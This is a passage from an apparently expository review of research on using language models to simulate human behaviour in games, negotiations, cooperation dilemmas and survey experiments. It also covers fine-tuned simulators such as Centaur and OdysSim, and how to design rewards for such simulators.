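| Shown a person's first 30 rounds | 27.1 | 21.9 | 76% | 33.5 | 0.05 |

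As in the 11–20 game, similar profits came from different behaviour. When told to seek risk, GPT-4o moved its prices in the expected direction but much too far, so it hardly sold anything.

When Feng and colleagues told the two Claude models in their study to seek risk, the models responded to the number of bidders more as people do, but their overall prices moved further from the human distribution. People set higher reserve prices when there were more bidders, although in the standard theory the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. Without instructions, the Claude models stopped raising their prices beyond four bidders. When told to seek risk, they kept raising them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's KS distance from the human distribution rose from 0.27 to 0.43.

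Examples of human play worked far better. Feng and colleagues showed GPT-4o one person's prices, profits and bids from the first 30 rounds and asked it to continue for the other 30. Its prices then had nearly the same average and spread as the human ones. Shuffling the example rounds made no difference, which suggests that the model had learned which prices the person tended to set, not how they changed them over time. In one of the published examples, it missed a person's sudden change of strategy. A program that picked at random from each person's earlier prices might also have come close, so it would be a useful baseline.

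Feng and colleagues' second task was the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If a newspaper costs $c$ and sells for $p$, the best order is the one that covers demand with probability $(p-c)/p$. With demand anywhere from 1 to 300, a cost of 3 and a price of 12, the best order is about 225. The models ordered close to this quantity with little variation, while people's orders varied widely. Risk instructions again moved the models' orders in the expected direction but made their variation less like people's, and examples of human play again gave the closest match.

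Examples are most useful when a developer has some records of the people to be simulated and wants more of the same behaviour. They are less likely to help in a new situation, and a few badly chosen examples can make the simulation worse, as the copying in the 11–20 game showed.

### More elaborate agents

A developer can also build more structure around the model. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, using a two-player version of the two-thirds guessing game. With two players, the lower guess always wins because two-thirds of the average is closer to it. The best guess is therefore 0, but only about 12% of students and 38% of experts chose it.

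Trencsenyi and colleagues varied how much the agent knew about its character (nothing, a short description or a full biography) and whether it predicted its opponent's guess in a separate step. Some agents also had to answer three questions before choosing: what kind of situation they were in, what kind of person they were, and what such a person should do. With two Claude models, this made 24 combinations.

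The most elaborate design brought the average reasoning depth of the smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, within 0.02 steps of the human average. But similar additions tended to move the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet further from people, and across all the designs, more elaborate ones did not reliably match people better. Predicting the opponent in a separate step had no significant effect. The Haiku result is also the best of many attempts, and because it concerns only an average, it doesn't show whether the agents' guesses varied as people's did.

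The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. Cera Palatsi and colleagues, who used the games from the Barcelona festival, found that Llama followed the human patterns of cooperation, while Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. They reproduced the human pattern without persona prompts. A developer whose prompts keep failing should therefore try another model before writing a longer persona prompt.

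### When prompt search overfits

Goodhart's law also applies, even without any training, when a developer tries prompts until one matches human data. Suppose the developer tests 24 equally good prompt designs whose scores differ only by chance. The best score will on average be about two standard errors better than the true value, and the apparent advantage will disappear when the developer tests that design again.

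More data from the same experiment corrects this kind of error, but the prompt may still fail when the experiment changes. Manning and Horton give the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. If people with \$20 offer between \$6 and \$9, a prompt to offer a random amount in that range will match them perfectly. It will also match any new group of people who play for \$20, so the usual practice of testing on held-out participants would not reveal the problem. With \$5 to share, the instruction makes no sense. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" might work for both amounts.

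Published results are also hard to judge because researchers can reasonably choose among different languages, roles, temperatures, models and answer formats. A reader who sees only the final choice cannot tell how many others failed. Gao and colleagues compare repeated prompt adjustment to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In 2025, the psychologist Jamie Cummins compared 252 defensible ways of setting up a simulated sample and found that they varied widely in how well they matched human data. Setups that did well on one measure, such as the distribution of answers, often did badly on another, such as the correlations between questionnaires. A researcher could therefore defend quite different conclusions about the same simulated population.

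The best safeguard is the held-out test described earlier, in which researchers fit the prompt on one set of studies, fix it, and test it on another. If they want to simulate negotiations over a new rule, the second set should cover different disputes with different stakes, not just more transcripts of the same dispute. The model version, temperature, language and scoring method must also stay fixed, because changing any of them after seeing the test results restarts the search. Registering the plan in advance and running the agents before collecting the human answers, as Manning and Horton did, lets readers check that the researchers changed nothing after seeing the results.

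The test should include the usual baselines and the same model without special instructions. If the prompt fails and the researcher rewrites it in response, the test studies become part of the fitting data, and the new version must be tested on new studies.

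## Letting simulated agents negotiate and cooperate

Most of the tests so far compared single answers, or one player's choices, with human data. A good score on Psych-201 or SimBench does not show that a model can simulate a negotiation, because a small bias in each reply can build up over a conversation. Andric tested this with an exercise much like the regulator's, in which five simulated parties bargain over a rule.

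### Five parties and fifteen turns

Andric built three settings. In the first, a financial regulator negotiates with two banks, a trade association and a public interest group over limits on trading. The second is the same except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, an electricity authority and four other parties negotiate over whose power to cut first in an emergency.

The agents take turns, so each gets only three of the fifteen. On its turn, an agent sees its own goals and limits, a description of the situation and the previous five turns. It then chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gives a short reason. Every prompt also includes a statement that the authority will decide any unresolved issues after the final turn.

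A fixed rule classifies how the talks end, based on the last ten turns. A compromise requires at least 30% of the moves to be concessions, from at least two agents. A consensus requires at least 80% of the moves to be support or concessions, including every move in the final round. If the talks meet neither condition and nobody walks out, they count as ending without agreement.

The agents ran in up to three versions. One had no extra help, and one used the provider's reasoning mode. Before each move, the third rewrote a private notebook with five short fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. The table shows how many runs ended in agreement, with the three versions combined.

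| Model | No extra help | Reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | – | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. With it, 141 of 180 reached one.

The April 2026 version of the paper argued that reasoning made the simulation worse and presented the notebook as the more humanlike alternative. But the agents failed just as completely without reasoning, so the outcomes could not show that reasoning did any harm. In the current version, Andric claims only that reasoning leaves fidelity unchanged, and presents the notebook as proof that agreement is possible, not as a remedy. In a later rerun that gave DeepSeek more room to reason, 2 of 45 runs reached agreement, which hardly changes the result.

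Andric also tried to find out why the notebook worked. The agents reached no agreements in 180 runs when given longer replies, a free-form scratchpad, notebooks with other fields, or a ready-made summary of who had softened. A notebook that tracked the same things as the original without using the word "concessions" still led to compromise in all 10 runs. So the agents apparently had to write their own notes on the state of the negotiation. Writing down what the others gave up may make a concession a more natural continuation for the model, but the experiments do not test this.

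Agents with both reasoning and the notebook sometimes still reached agreement. In the first setting, DeepSeek did so in 12 of 15 runs and Gemini in 7. GPT-5.2 never did, but 64% of its moves were unusable, and the program recorded those as opposition.

That default matters for anyone who builds a similar simulation, because it makes an agent that has failed look like one that refuses to concede. In one early batch, every GPT-5.2 call failed, and the results would have shown no agreement in any of the 15 runs if Andric had not noticed the errors and rerun the batch. Unusable moves cannot explain the main result, however. Even if all of them had been concessions, no reasoning group of 15 runs would have had more than three agreements.

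### Varied talks with the same ending

DeepSeek with reasoning produced the most misleading results, in the electricity setting. All 15 runs ended without agreement, even though the agents used a wide mix of moves, with an entropy of 54% of the maximum (63% when they had the notebook). In 14 of the runs (93%), at least one agent that had opposed or countered a proposal later supported one or conceded. No two runs followed the same sequence of moves.

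A developer who checked for varied moves, agents that soften their positions, or differences between runs would have approved this simulator, because all three checks look at the course of the talks and the failure is in how they end. The same checks would have caught GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whose agents countered on all 225 turns in the first setting.

DeepSeek's agents softened in 93% of runs, but the softening was often shallow. They made 41 supporting moves but only 8 concessions in the 15 runs, so at least 6 of the 14 runs with softening contained no concession. In one run, an agent praised another's proposal near the end, and the public interest group then demanded the removal of a clause in the final turn. Each move is believable, and a person reading the transcript might well expect the parties to settle soon.

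### Screening for implausible endings

Andric had no human negotiations to compare with the simulated ones and so used a weaker test, a two-sided plausibility screen. The screen rejects a simulator if its negotiations nearly always fail or nearly always reach agreement, because no documented setting for bargaining among several parties has such uniform outcomes.

With only 15 runs, chance could make the endings look more uniform than they are, so the screen uses a confidence bound. If all 15 runs fail, the lower 95% bound on the true failure rate is

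$$\frac{15}{15+1.96^2}\approx 0.80.$$

The figure for all 135 reasoning runs together is 0.97. Real negotiated rulemaking falls short of consensus about two-thirds of the time. If the simulated talks failed at the same rate, 15 failures in a row would happen only about once in 440 attempts.

The notebook fails the screen for the opposite reason, because agents using it agree too often. Gemini's agents compromised in all 15 runs of the first setting, which gives the same bound of 0.80, and they reached agreement in all 30 runs of a later repeat, whereas real parties sometimes walk away with nothing. But this criticism applies mainly to Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 with the notebook agreed in 5 of 15 runs in the first setting, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%.

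Passing the screen would not prove much, because a program that ended each negotiation by tossing a coin would pass. Andric accepts this and presents the screen only as a way to disqualify simulators.

### Whether holding out was sensible

These failures don't show that the agents are unlike people, because nobody has run this negotiation with people. All three settings also use the same protocol, which may reward stubbornness. The parties face no penalty for failing to agree, and according to the prompt, the authority will decide "based on positions taken". A party that softens its position might therefore get a worse decision. Since the settings have no numerical payoffs, a researcher cannot calculate whether holding out was worthwhile or how often a quantal responder would do it.

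Andric gives three replies. The first is that simple programs following textbook bargaining strategies often reached agreement under the same rules. In the first setting, the results out of 15 runs were:

| Scripted strategy | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Concede more often as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| Mixed group of strategies | 13 |
| Support a deal once others have softened enough | 7 |
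| Concede mainly after somebody else has | 0 |
| Never concede | 0 |

This shows that agreement is possible, but the programs conceded because Andric wrote them to, however much they lost by it. The fifth row is also a problem for the screen, which would reject as implausible a group of agents that wait for the other side to move first. Yet waiting is a familiar human strategy, and Andric took it from research on negotiation. Real groups probably contain a mixture of strategies, and the mixed group did usually agree.

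The second reply is that agents who were rationally holding out would produce flat, repetitive transcripts, whereas DeepSeek's agents explored and softened. This doesn't work for GPT-5.2, whose transcripts were flat. It is also inconclusive for DeepSeek, because a human negotiator who plans to hold out may still sound friendly.

Andric points out that the agents with a notebook mostly reached agreement even though they had the same deadline. The deadline therefore cannot explain the difference between the versions. It could still explain why the agents without a notebook held out, and people might have done the same.

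Even so, human groups probably would not fail nearly 100% of the time, because people misjudge their position and tire of arguing. A planner should not use these agents to estimate how often talks will fail. Measuring the error in such an estimate would require running the same negotiation, with the same fifteen turns, with a few dozen human groups.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

Reasoning did not change how the negotiations ended, but it has changed behaviour in cooperation games. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by *free-riding*, which means keeping their own money and still taking a share of the pot.

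Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In each round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. Contributions to a group's pot were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members, so with all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

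The human figures in the table come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The researchers adapted that experiment's design, so the human baseline was not measured under exactly the same conditions as the agents' results.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
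| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

The reasoning models contributed less than people did, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. But they were closer to people in how they enforced cooperation. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama contributed about as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. A researcher who used Llama to test a new penalty would therefore see a human level of cooperation that didn't depend on punishment.

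Within o3-mini, greater reasoning effort also brought average contributions closer to the human figure. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so it only weakly suggests that the relationship between the amount of reasoning and its effect is not simple.

People's contributions were high partly because they could punish free-riders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that contributions in ordinary public goods games usually start fairly high and then decline. Agents that kept contributing nearly everything in such a game would be less faithful to human behaviour than agents whose contributions fell.

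This makes it hard to judge how faithfully the models in a second study reproduce human behaviour. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in one-round games that offered no chance to punish. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

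| Models | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but Claude hardly changed and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated to begin with. Prompting GPT-4o to work through its decision in 15 steps also reduced its cooperation in the public goods game from 96% to 33%.

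Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only o1 agents earned an average of 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, but GPT-4o gradually cooperated less, which lowered the whole group's earnings.

The comparison with people is based on a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster cooperated more. Li and Shirado see the same tendency in the models, though they acknowledge that researchers still dispute what the human result means. They report no human cooperation rates for their own versions of the games, so a fall from 96% to 20% could bring a model's cooperation rate closer to the human rate or take it further away.

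### When cooperation pays

Newer models defect in one-round games even without reasoning. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas, and all of them, large and small, consistently defected when the game had a single round. However, the agents had been given selfish goals, so defecting also followed their instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so their results are better evidence of what models do by default.

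Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperation could serve a player's own interest. They let the agents play repeatedly, see their partners' records, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts. To see how a contract works, suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both first agree that a lone defector will pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

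In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediators increased cooperation the most. Repeating the game helped much less when partners kept changing. The agents mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. *CoopEval* compares models and rules, but its main findings don't include a human baseline. An agent that cooperates only under a binding contract may be a good solver, but it resembles a person in this respect only if people would need the contract too.

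GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource they can exhaust, seems to contradict the findings on reasoning. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues, smaller models consistently depleted the resource despite good intentions, so stronger models sustained it longer. A capable agent has a selfish reason to hold back in GovSim, because it gets nothing more once the resource collapses. It has no such reason in a one-round public goods game, so greater capability can raise cooperation in one game and lower it in another. GovSim's results rank agents by performance, because it measures how long the resource lasts, not whether agents manage it as a human group would.

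### People and models in the same games

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people, using published human data and closely matched instructions. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Some games had a fixed number of rounds, and others continued after each round with a known probability.

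With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 260 points each. A player who always defects against someone who never forgives gets 100 points in the first round and 35 in each later round, or about 205 in total. At a 50% chance, cooperating earns 130 points and defecting earns slightly more, 135. The table shows the percentage of the time that people and models cooperated. The last row gives the average distance from the human rate over all six versions, calculated from the unrounded figures.

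| Version | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10 | 22 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 38 | 25 |
| Two rounds | 10 | 38 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 38 |
| Four rounds | 21 | 47 | 3 | 21 | 2 | 31 | 41 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9 | 31 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 63 |
| 50% chance | 27 | 48 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 100 | 65 |
| 75% chance | 38 | 37 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 99 | 66 |
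| Average distance | – | 18 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 46 | 30 |

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than people in every version, while Claude 3.7 with reasoning cooperated more than people in every version. o1 was slightly closer to people than GPT-4o was, because GPT-4o usually cooperated more than people did. The DeepSeek model without reasoning was clearly closer to people than DeepSeek-R1. A lower cooperation rate therefore does not by itself show that a model behaves less like people.

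People cooperated steadily more as another round became more likely, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. At a 75% chance of another round, the six models' average cooperation rate was 37.8%, close to the human rate of 37.6%, but individual models ranged from 1% to 99%. Claude 3.5 also reacted strongly to wording. A game with a 0% chance of continuing is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time in one and 38% in the other.

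Each model made at most 32 choices in the one-round games, so small differences may be due to chance. The models also played against one another, while the people had played against people, and how much a player cooperates depends partly on the partner.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Zheng and colleagues had the models play two simple programs that people had also played. The first program tended to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the move that would beat the one it had just played. The second tended to switch after a win to the move that would lose to the one it had just played, and to repeat its move after a loss. Over 50 rounds, people beat the first program by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 but lost to the second by 6.4.

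Much of this probably comes from the models' habit of switching, after a loss, to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that plays scissors and loses to rock tends to play paper next. Paper usually beats the first program, which tends to repeat rock, but usually loses to the second, which tends to switch to scissors. People adapted to the second program by repeating their winning moves more often, while the models barely changed, so playing better against it would have made the models more like people.

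## Training a simulator on human records and on rewards

If prompting cannot change a habit that a model learned in training, such as switching after every loss, a developer can train the model further on records of people. The simplest method is imitation. The developer shows the model what a person saw and did, and adjusts it to give the person's next response a higher probability. This uses the same log loss as pretraining, applied to behaviour instead of web text. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and a reward scores how humanlike they are.

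### Imitating ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains transcripts of 60,092 people making 10,681,650 choices in 160 experiments. Only the tokens that recorded people's responses counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict choices rather than instructions. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on with 0.15% as many parameters, which took about five days on one graphics processor. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

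The table shows the average log loss on data that Centaur had not seen. The last column gives the results of models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for gambles.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
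| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices new people made, compared with 56% for Llama. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other three tests were meant to be progressively harder. The first replaced the spaceships of the original story with magic carpets. The second had players choose among three options, a fairly small step from the training data, which included games with two options and with more than three. The third tested logical reasoning, which no study in Psych-101 covered.

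In these tests, Centaur was always given the person's actual choices up to that point. A simulator has to continue from its own earlier choices, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on three tasks. One was the two-step task, in which some people simply repeat what was rewarded, others plan ahead using what they know about the game, and many combine the two. Centaur's simulated players included all three types, so it had learned something about how people differ as well as how they behave on average. In another task, Centaur had to predict other players' moves. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about an artificial player, and human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

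The gain of *d* = 0.28 that Binz and colleagues reported in 2026 on experiments new to Centaur has a standard error of 0.10, so the true average gain probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.48. The estimate of 0.28 is twice the size of the average harm from reasoning training.

### The dispute over instructions

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it did best. They removed the instructions but kept the round-by-round record, replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, or removed everything except the person's sequence of choices. They argued that if Centaur understood the tasks, its predictions should fall to about chance without the task information, and it should answer J when told to.

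Centaur predicted people best with the original text. With misleading instructions or none, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two. When only the choices were left in the text, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. An earlier critique by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had removed only the crucial information from the instructions. According to Liu and Ding, Centaur stayed well ahead of the specialised models in that test too.

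One likely shortcut is to predict a person's next choice from their previous ones. Suppose someone choosing between two buttons repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this habit has a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 guess. Its geometric mean probability for the button the person chose is 61%, which is close to Centaur's average on new people, although the model uses no information about the task. Learning the habit is reasonable because it is real human behaviour, but a model that relies on it will respond too little when a researcher changes the payoffs to see how people respond.

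The other two tests are harder to interpret. In one of the tasks, people decide which trees to plant, and the record states each tree's features, the person's choice, the points earned and what the other choice would have earned. A careful reader could work out most of the task from that record. The instruction to output J comes before the record of a person who often pressed something else, so a good predictor of that person should soon disregard the instruction. A better test would also give people the changed instructions and compare their new choices with the model's.

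Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* asked the Centaur team about these findings but received no response before publication. The Psych-201 result is relevant because a model that had memorised quirks of particular experiments should gain nothing on new ones, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since a tendency to repeat choices would also carry over to new experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in the article, thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but haven't refuted the wider programme, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text.

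Centaur's behaviour when it has to act is more direct evidence against it. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that, according to critics, it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. A language model has access to every digit in its prompt, so it would have to learn to forget some to match human recall. Centaur also did little better than chance on the task with the biased button. A low log loss on people's next choices therefore does not show that a model can replace a person in a new experiment, where there is no human record to continue.

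Some critics object more broadly to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that does not. Someone who needs only realistic survey answers can accept this limitation, but a simulator that produces human answers through a different process is more likely to go wrong when conditions change.

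### Imitating answers to survey experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate people's answers in survey experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. Each example gives the model a person's demographics, the text the person read and a question, and the model learns to predict the person's answer. They call the resulting models Socrates.

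Training used 170 studies, and testing used the other 40. *Accuracy* in the table is 100% minus the average error, measured as a percentage of the answer scale. *Distance* is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, averaged over questions and experimental conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows the distance between the human data and random resamples of it, which estimates how much distance chance alone would produce.

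| Model | Accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Prompted to reason, no training | 72.7 | 0.166 |
| Trained on answers | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 67.6 | 0.164 |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

Before training, Qwen matched the human distributions no better than a uniform guess. Training it to imitate people closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the resampled data, but prompting the untrained model to reason first achieved about 70% of that improvement. For the explanations in the fifth row, GPT-4o-mini made up a reason for each person's answer after being shown it. Adding these explanations to the training made both measures worse than training on the answers alone. Training on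 the answers alone had already lowered accuracy, as one would expect of a better sampler.

The sixth row shows the result of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one response over another. Each pair consisted of a person's own answer and a different answer that somebody else gave to the same question. DPO gave the best accuracy but a weaker match to the distribution, and the way the pairs are built may explain both. The model learns from these pairs how people's answers differ, but it learns much less about how common each answer is, because over many random pairs each answer is preferred about as often as it is rejected.

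Data from the same study helped much more than data from other studies. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three-quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, or to 0.063 with explanations. Both are below the 0.090 they got by resampling the human data. For new questions within studies included in the training data, the distance fell only to 0.125, or 0.114 with explanations. Imitation is therefore most useful to a researcher who has already tested several versions of a message on people and wants to predict how they would respond to another.

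These results are all about groups. On the same split of studies, Ahn and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model explained under 1% of how individuals in the new studies deviated from the average answer. The data also cover only Americans answering closed questions.

### What a reward could measure

Imitation has drawbacks that lead developers to add rewards. The log loss weights every token equally, so the one word in a long customer message that accepts or refuses an offer counts no more than a comma. The model is also trained on conversations between people, but in a simulation it has to continue conversations that include its own output. If each turn has a 5% chance of producing something no person would say, only 46% of fifteen-turn conversations will be free of such errors, and each error becomes part of the text that the model continues.

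More training data improves prediction only slowly. In *OdysSim*, the June 2026 study by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, increasing the training text sixteenfold, from 250 million to 4 billion tokens, lowered *perplexity* by only 4% to 6%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the log loss. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

The most direct reward gives the agent a point when its action matches the recorded one. This is the same as the accuracy measure, so it teaches the agent to always give the most common answer. A KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the human distribution reduces this effect. With the 50/30/20 split used earlier, the best policy is about 56/27/17 at $\lambda=1$, but 91/7/2 at $\lambda=0.1$. Another solution is to have the agent state probabilities and reward it by log score, which is highest on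 average when the probabilities are right.

A classifier's estimate of how likely an answer is to have come from a person can also serve as a reward. Suppose the agent answers A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%. A perfect classifier would give A a 36% probability of having come from a person, B 79% and C 91%. C scores so high because the agent hardly ever says it. An agent rewarded by this classifier would learn to say only C, the least common human answer, so the developer has to retrain the classifier as the agent changes. Every answer gets 50% only when the agent matches the human distribution, and the agent then can't increase its reward by changing.

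For free conversation, developers often use a language model to judge replies. The model can assess whether a reply fits a character or situation even if no person ever wrote that reply. But like a human judge, it usually scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't detect a lack of variety across replies.

### OdysSim's first stage: more imitation

*OdysSim* combines both approaches at a large scale. The team collected 21.4 million interactions, about 10 billion tokens, from 62 public datasets. The data include Reddit threads, US Supreme Court arguments, conversations with chatbots, Psych-101 and SocSci210. In the chatbot conversations, the team swapped the roles so that the model learned to write the person's messages.

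Many of the conversations came without any description of the speakers, so GPT-5.4-mini wrote one for each side. It was given only the first 60% of the turns, so that the descriptions wouldn't reveal how the conversation ended. A small model trained without these descriptions had a 13% higher perplexity when the team tested it with them. Some of the datasets also contain dialogue written by language models, such as negotiations in which GPT-4 played both sides, so the model was imitating language models as well as people.

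The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models because they expected assistant models to be too wordy, too agreeable and too similar to one another. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on this collection lowered its perplexity from 12.5 to 5.0 overall, and from 14.2 to 7.6 on conversations. The model's style also changed. For the same prompts, the median reply was 23 words for humans, 18 for models trained this way and 83 for GPT-5.5. Stock phrases such as "Of course!" appeared in 6.4% of human replies but only 3.5% of the trained model's.

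The team also tested how much keeping some assistant skills worsens the prediction of human behaviour. They replaced part of the human-behaviour data with ordinary assistant data (code, mathematics and instructions) and measured the log loss on both kinds of text. A 10% share of assistant data lowered the assistant loss by 0.13 nats and raised the behaviour loss by only 0.013. Between 10% and 30%, the behaviour loss rose about as much as the assistant loss fell, and between 30% and 50% it rose twice as much as the assistant loss fell. This resembles the pattern in the KL formula, where the first step away from human behaviour reduces faithfulness only slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-behaviour data did better on both kinds of text than any of the 4-billion-parameter mixtures, so a developer with enough computing power can avoid part of the trade-off by using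 a larger model.

### The second stage: rewards for each task

After imitation training, the team used reinforcement learning on the 23 tasks of SOUL, the index that MIMESIS also used. They trained a separate expert for each task, because some tasks improved slowly or stalled when the team trained on all 23 at once. Each expert wrote eight replies to the same prompt, and training made the replies with above-average scores more probable. Some tasks had a recorded answer to compare replies with. On others, a language model scored the reply and usually wrote a critique, and the expert then tried again with the critique in its prompt. The team trained on both attempts so that the model would learn to write the better reply without the critique.

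The written critiques helped in Sotopia, a set of social scenarios such as a landlord and a tenant negotiating rent. The judge scores the agent on seven things, including whether it reaches its goal and keeps its secrets. Plain reinforcement learning adds these scores into one number, so the smaller ones have little effect on training. Training with critiques improved most of the separate scores, especially the one for keeping secrets.

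To merge the experts, the team had each one answer its prompts eight times and kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The last stage of training for the final model was to train the imitation model on the 58,702 examples that remained after filtering. The experts had started from the assistant version of Qwen3 and were trained without a KL penalty.

Keeping only the best of eight answers can remove a lot of variety. Suppose people answer A half the time and a simulator reproduces that split exactly. If a judge always rates A even slightly higher than the alternatives, the best of eight answers will be A 99.6% of the time. One of the 23 tasks, MirrorBench, partly measures variety of wording, and the final model scored well on it. But varied wording can hide uniform content, as Karouzos and colleagues found with short stories.

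The index gives the average score on the 23 tasks, out of 100. For the 8-billion-parameter base model it rose from 26.9 to 41.1 after imitation and to 64.6 after the second stage. GPT-5.5 scored 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.5. The team also trained models with one of the stages left out:

| Starting model | No training | Imitation only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
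| 8B base | 26.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| 8B assistant | 48.3 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

The rise from 26.9 to 41.1 looks less impressive next to the other two rows, where imitation alone lowered the score. The 8B base model also started 21 points below the smaller 4B one. Perhaps it had trouble giving answers in the required form, which imitation then taught it. After reward training, imitation added only 0.8 points to the 8B base model's score.

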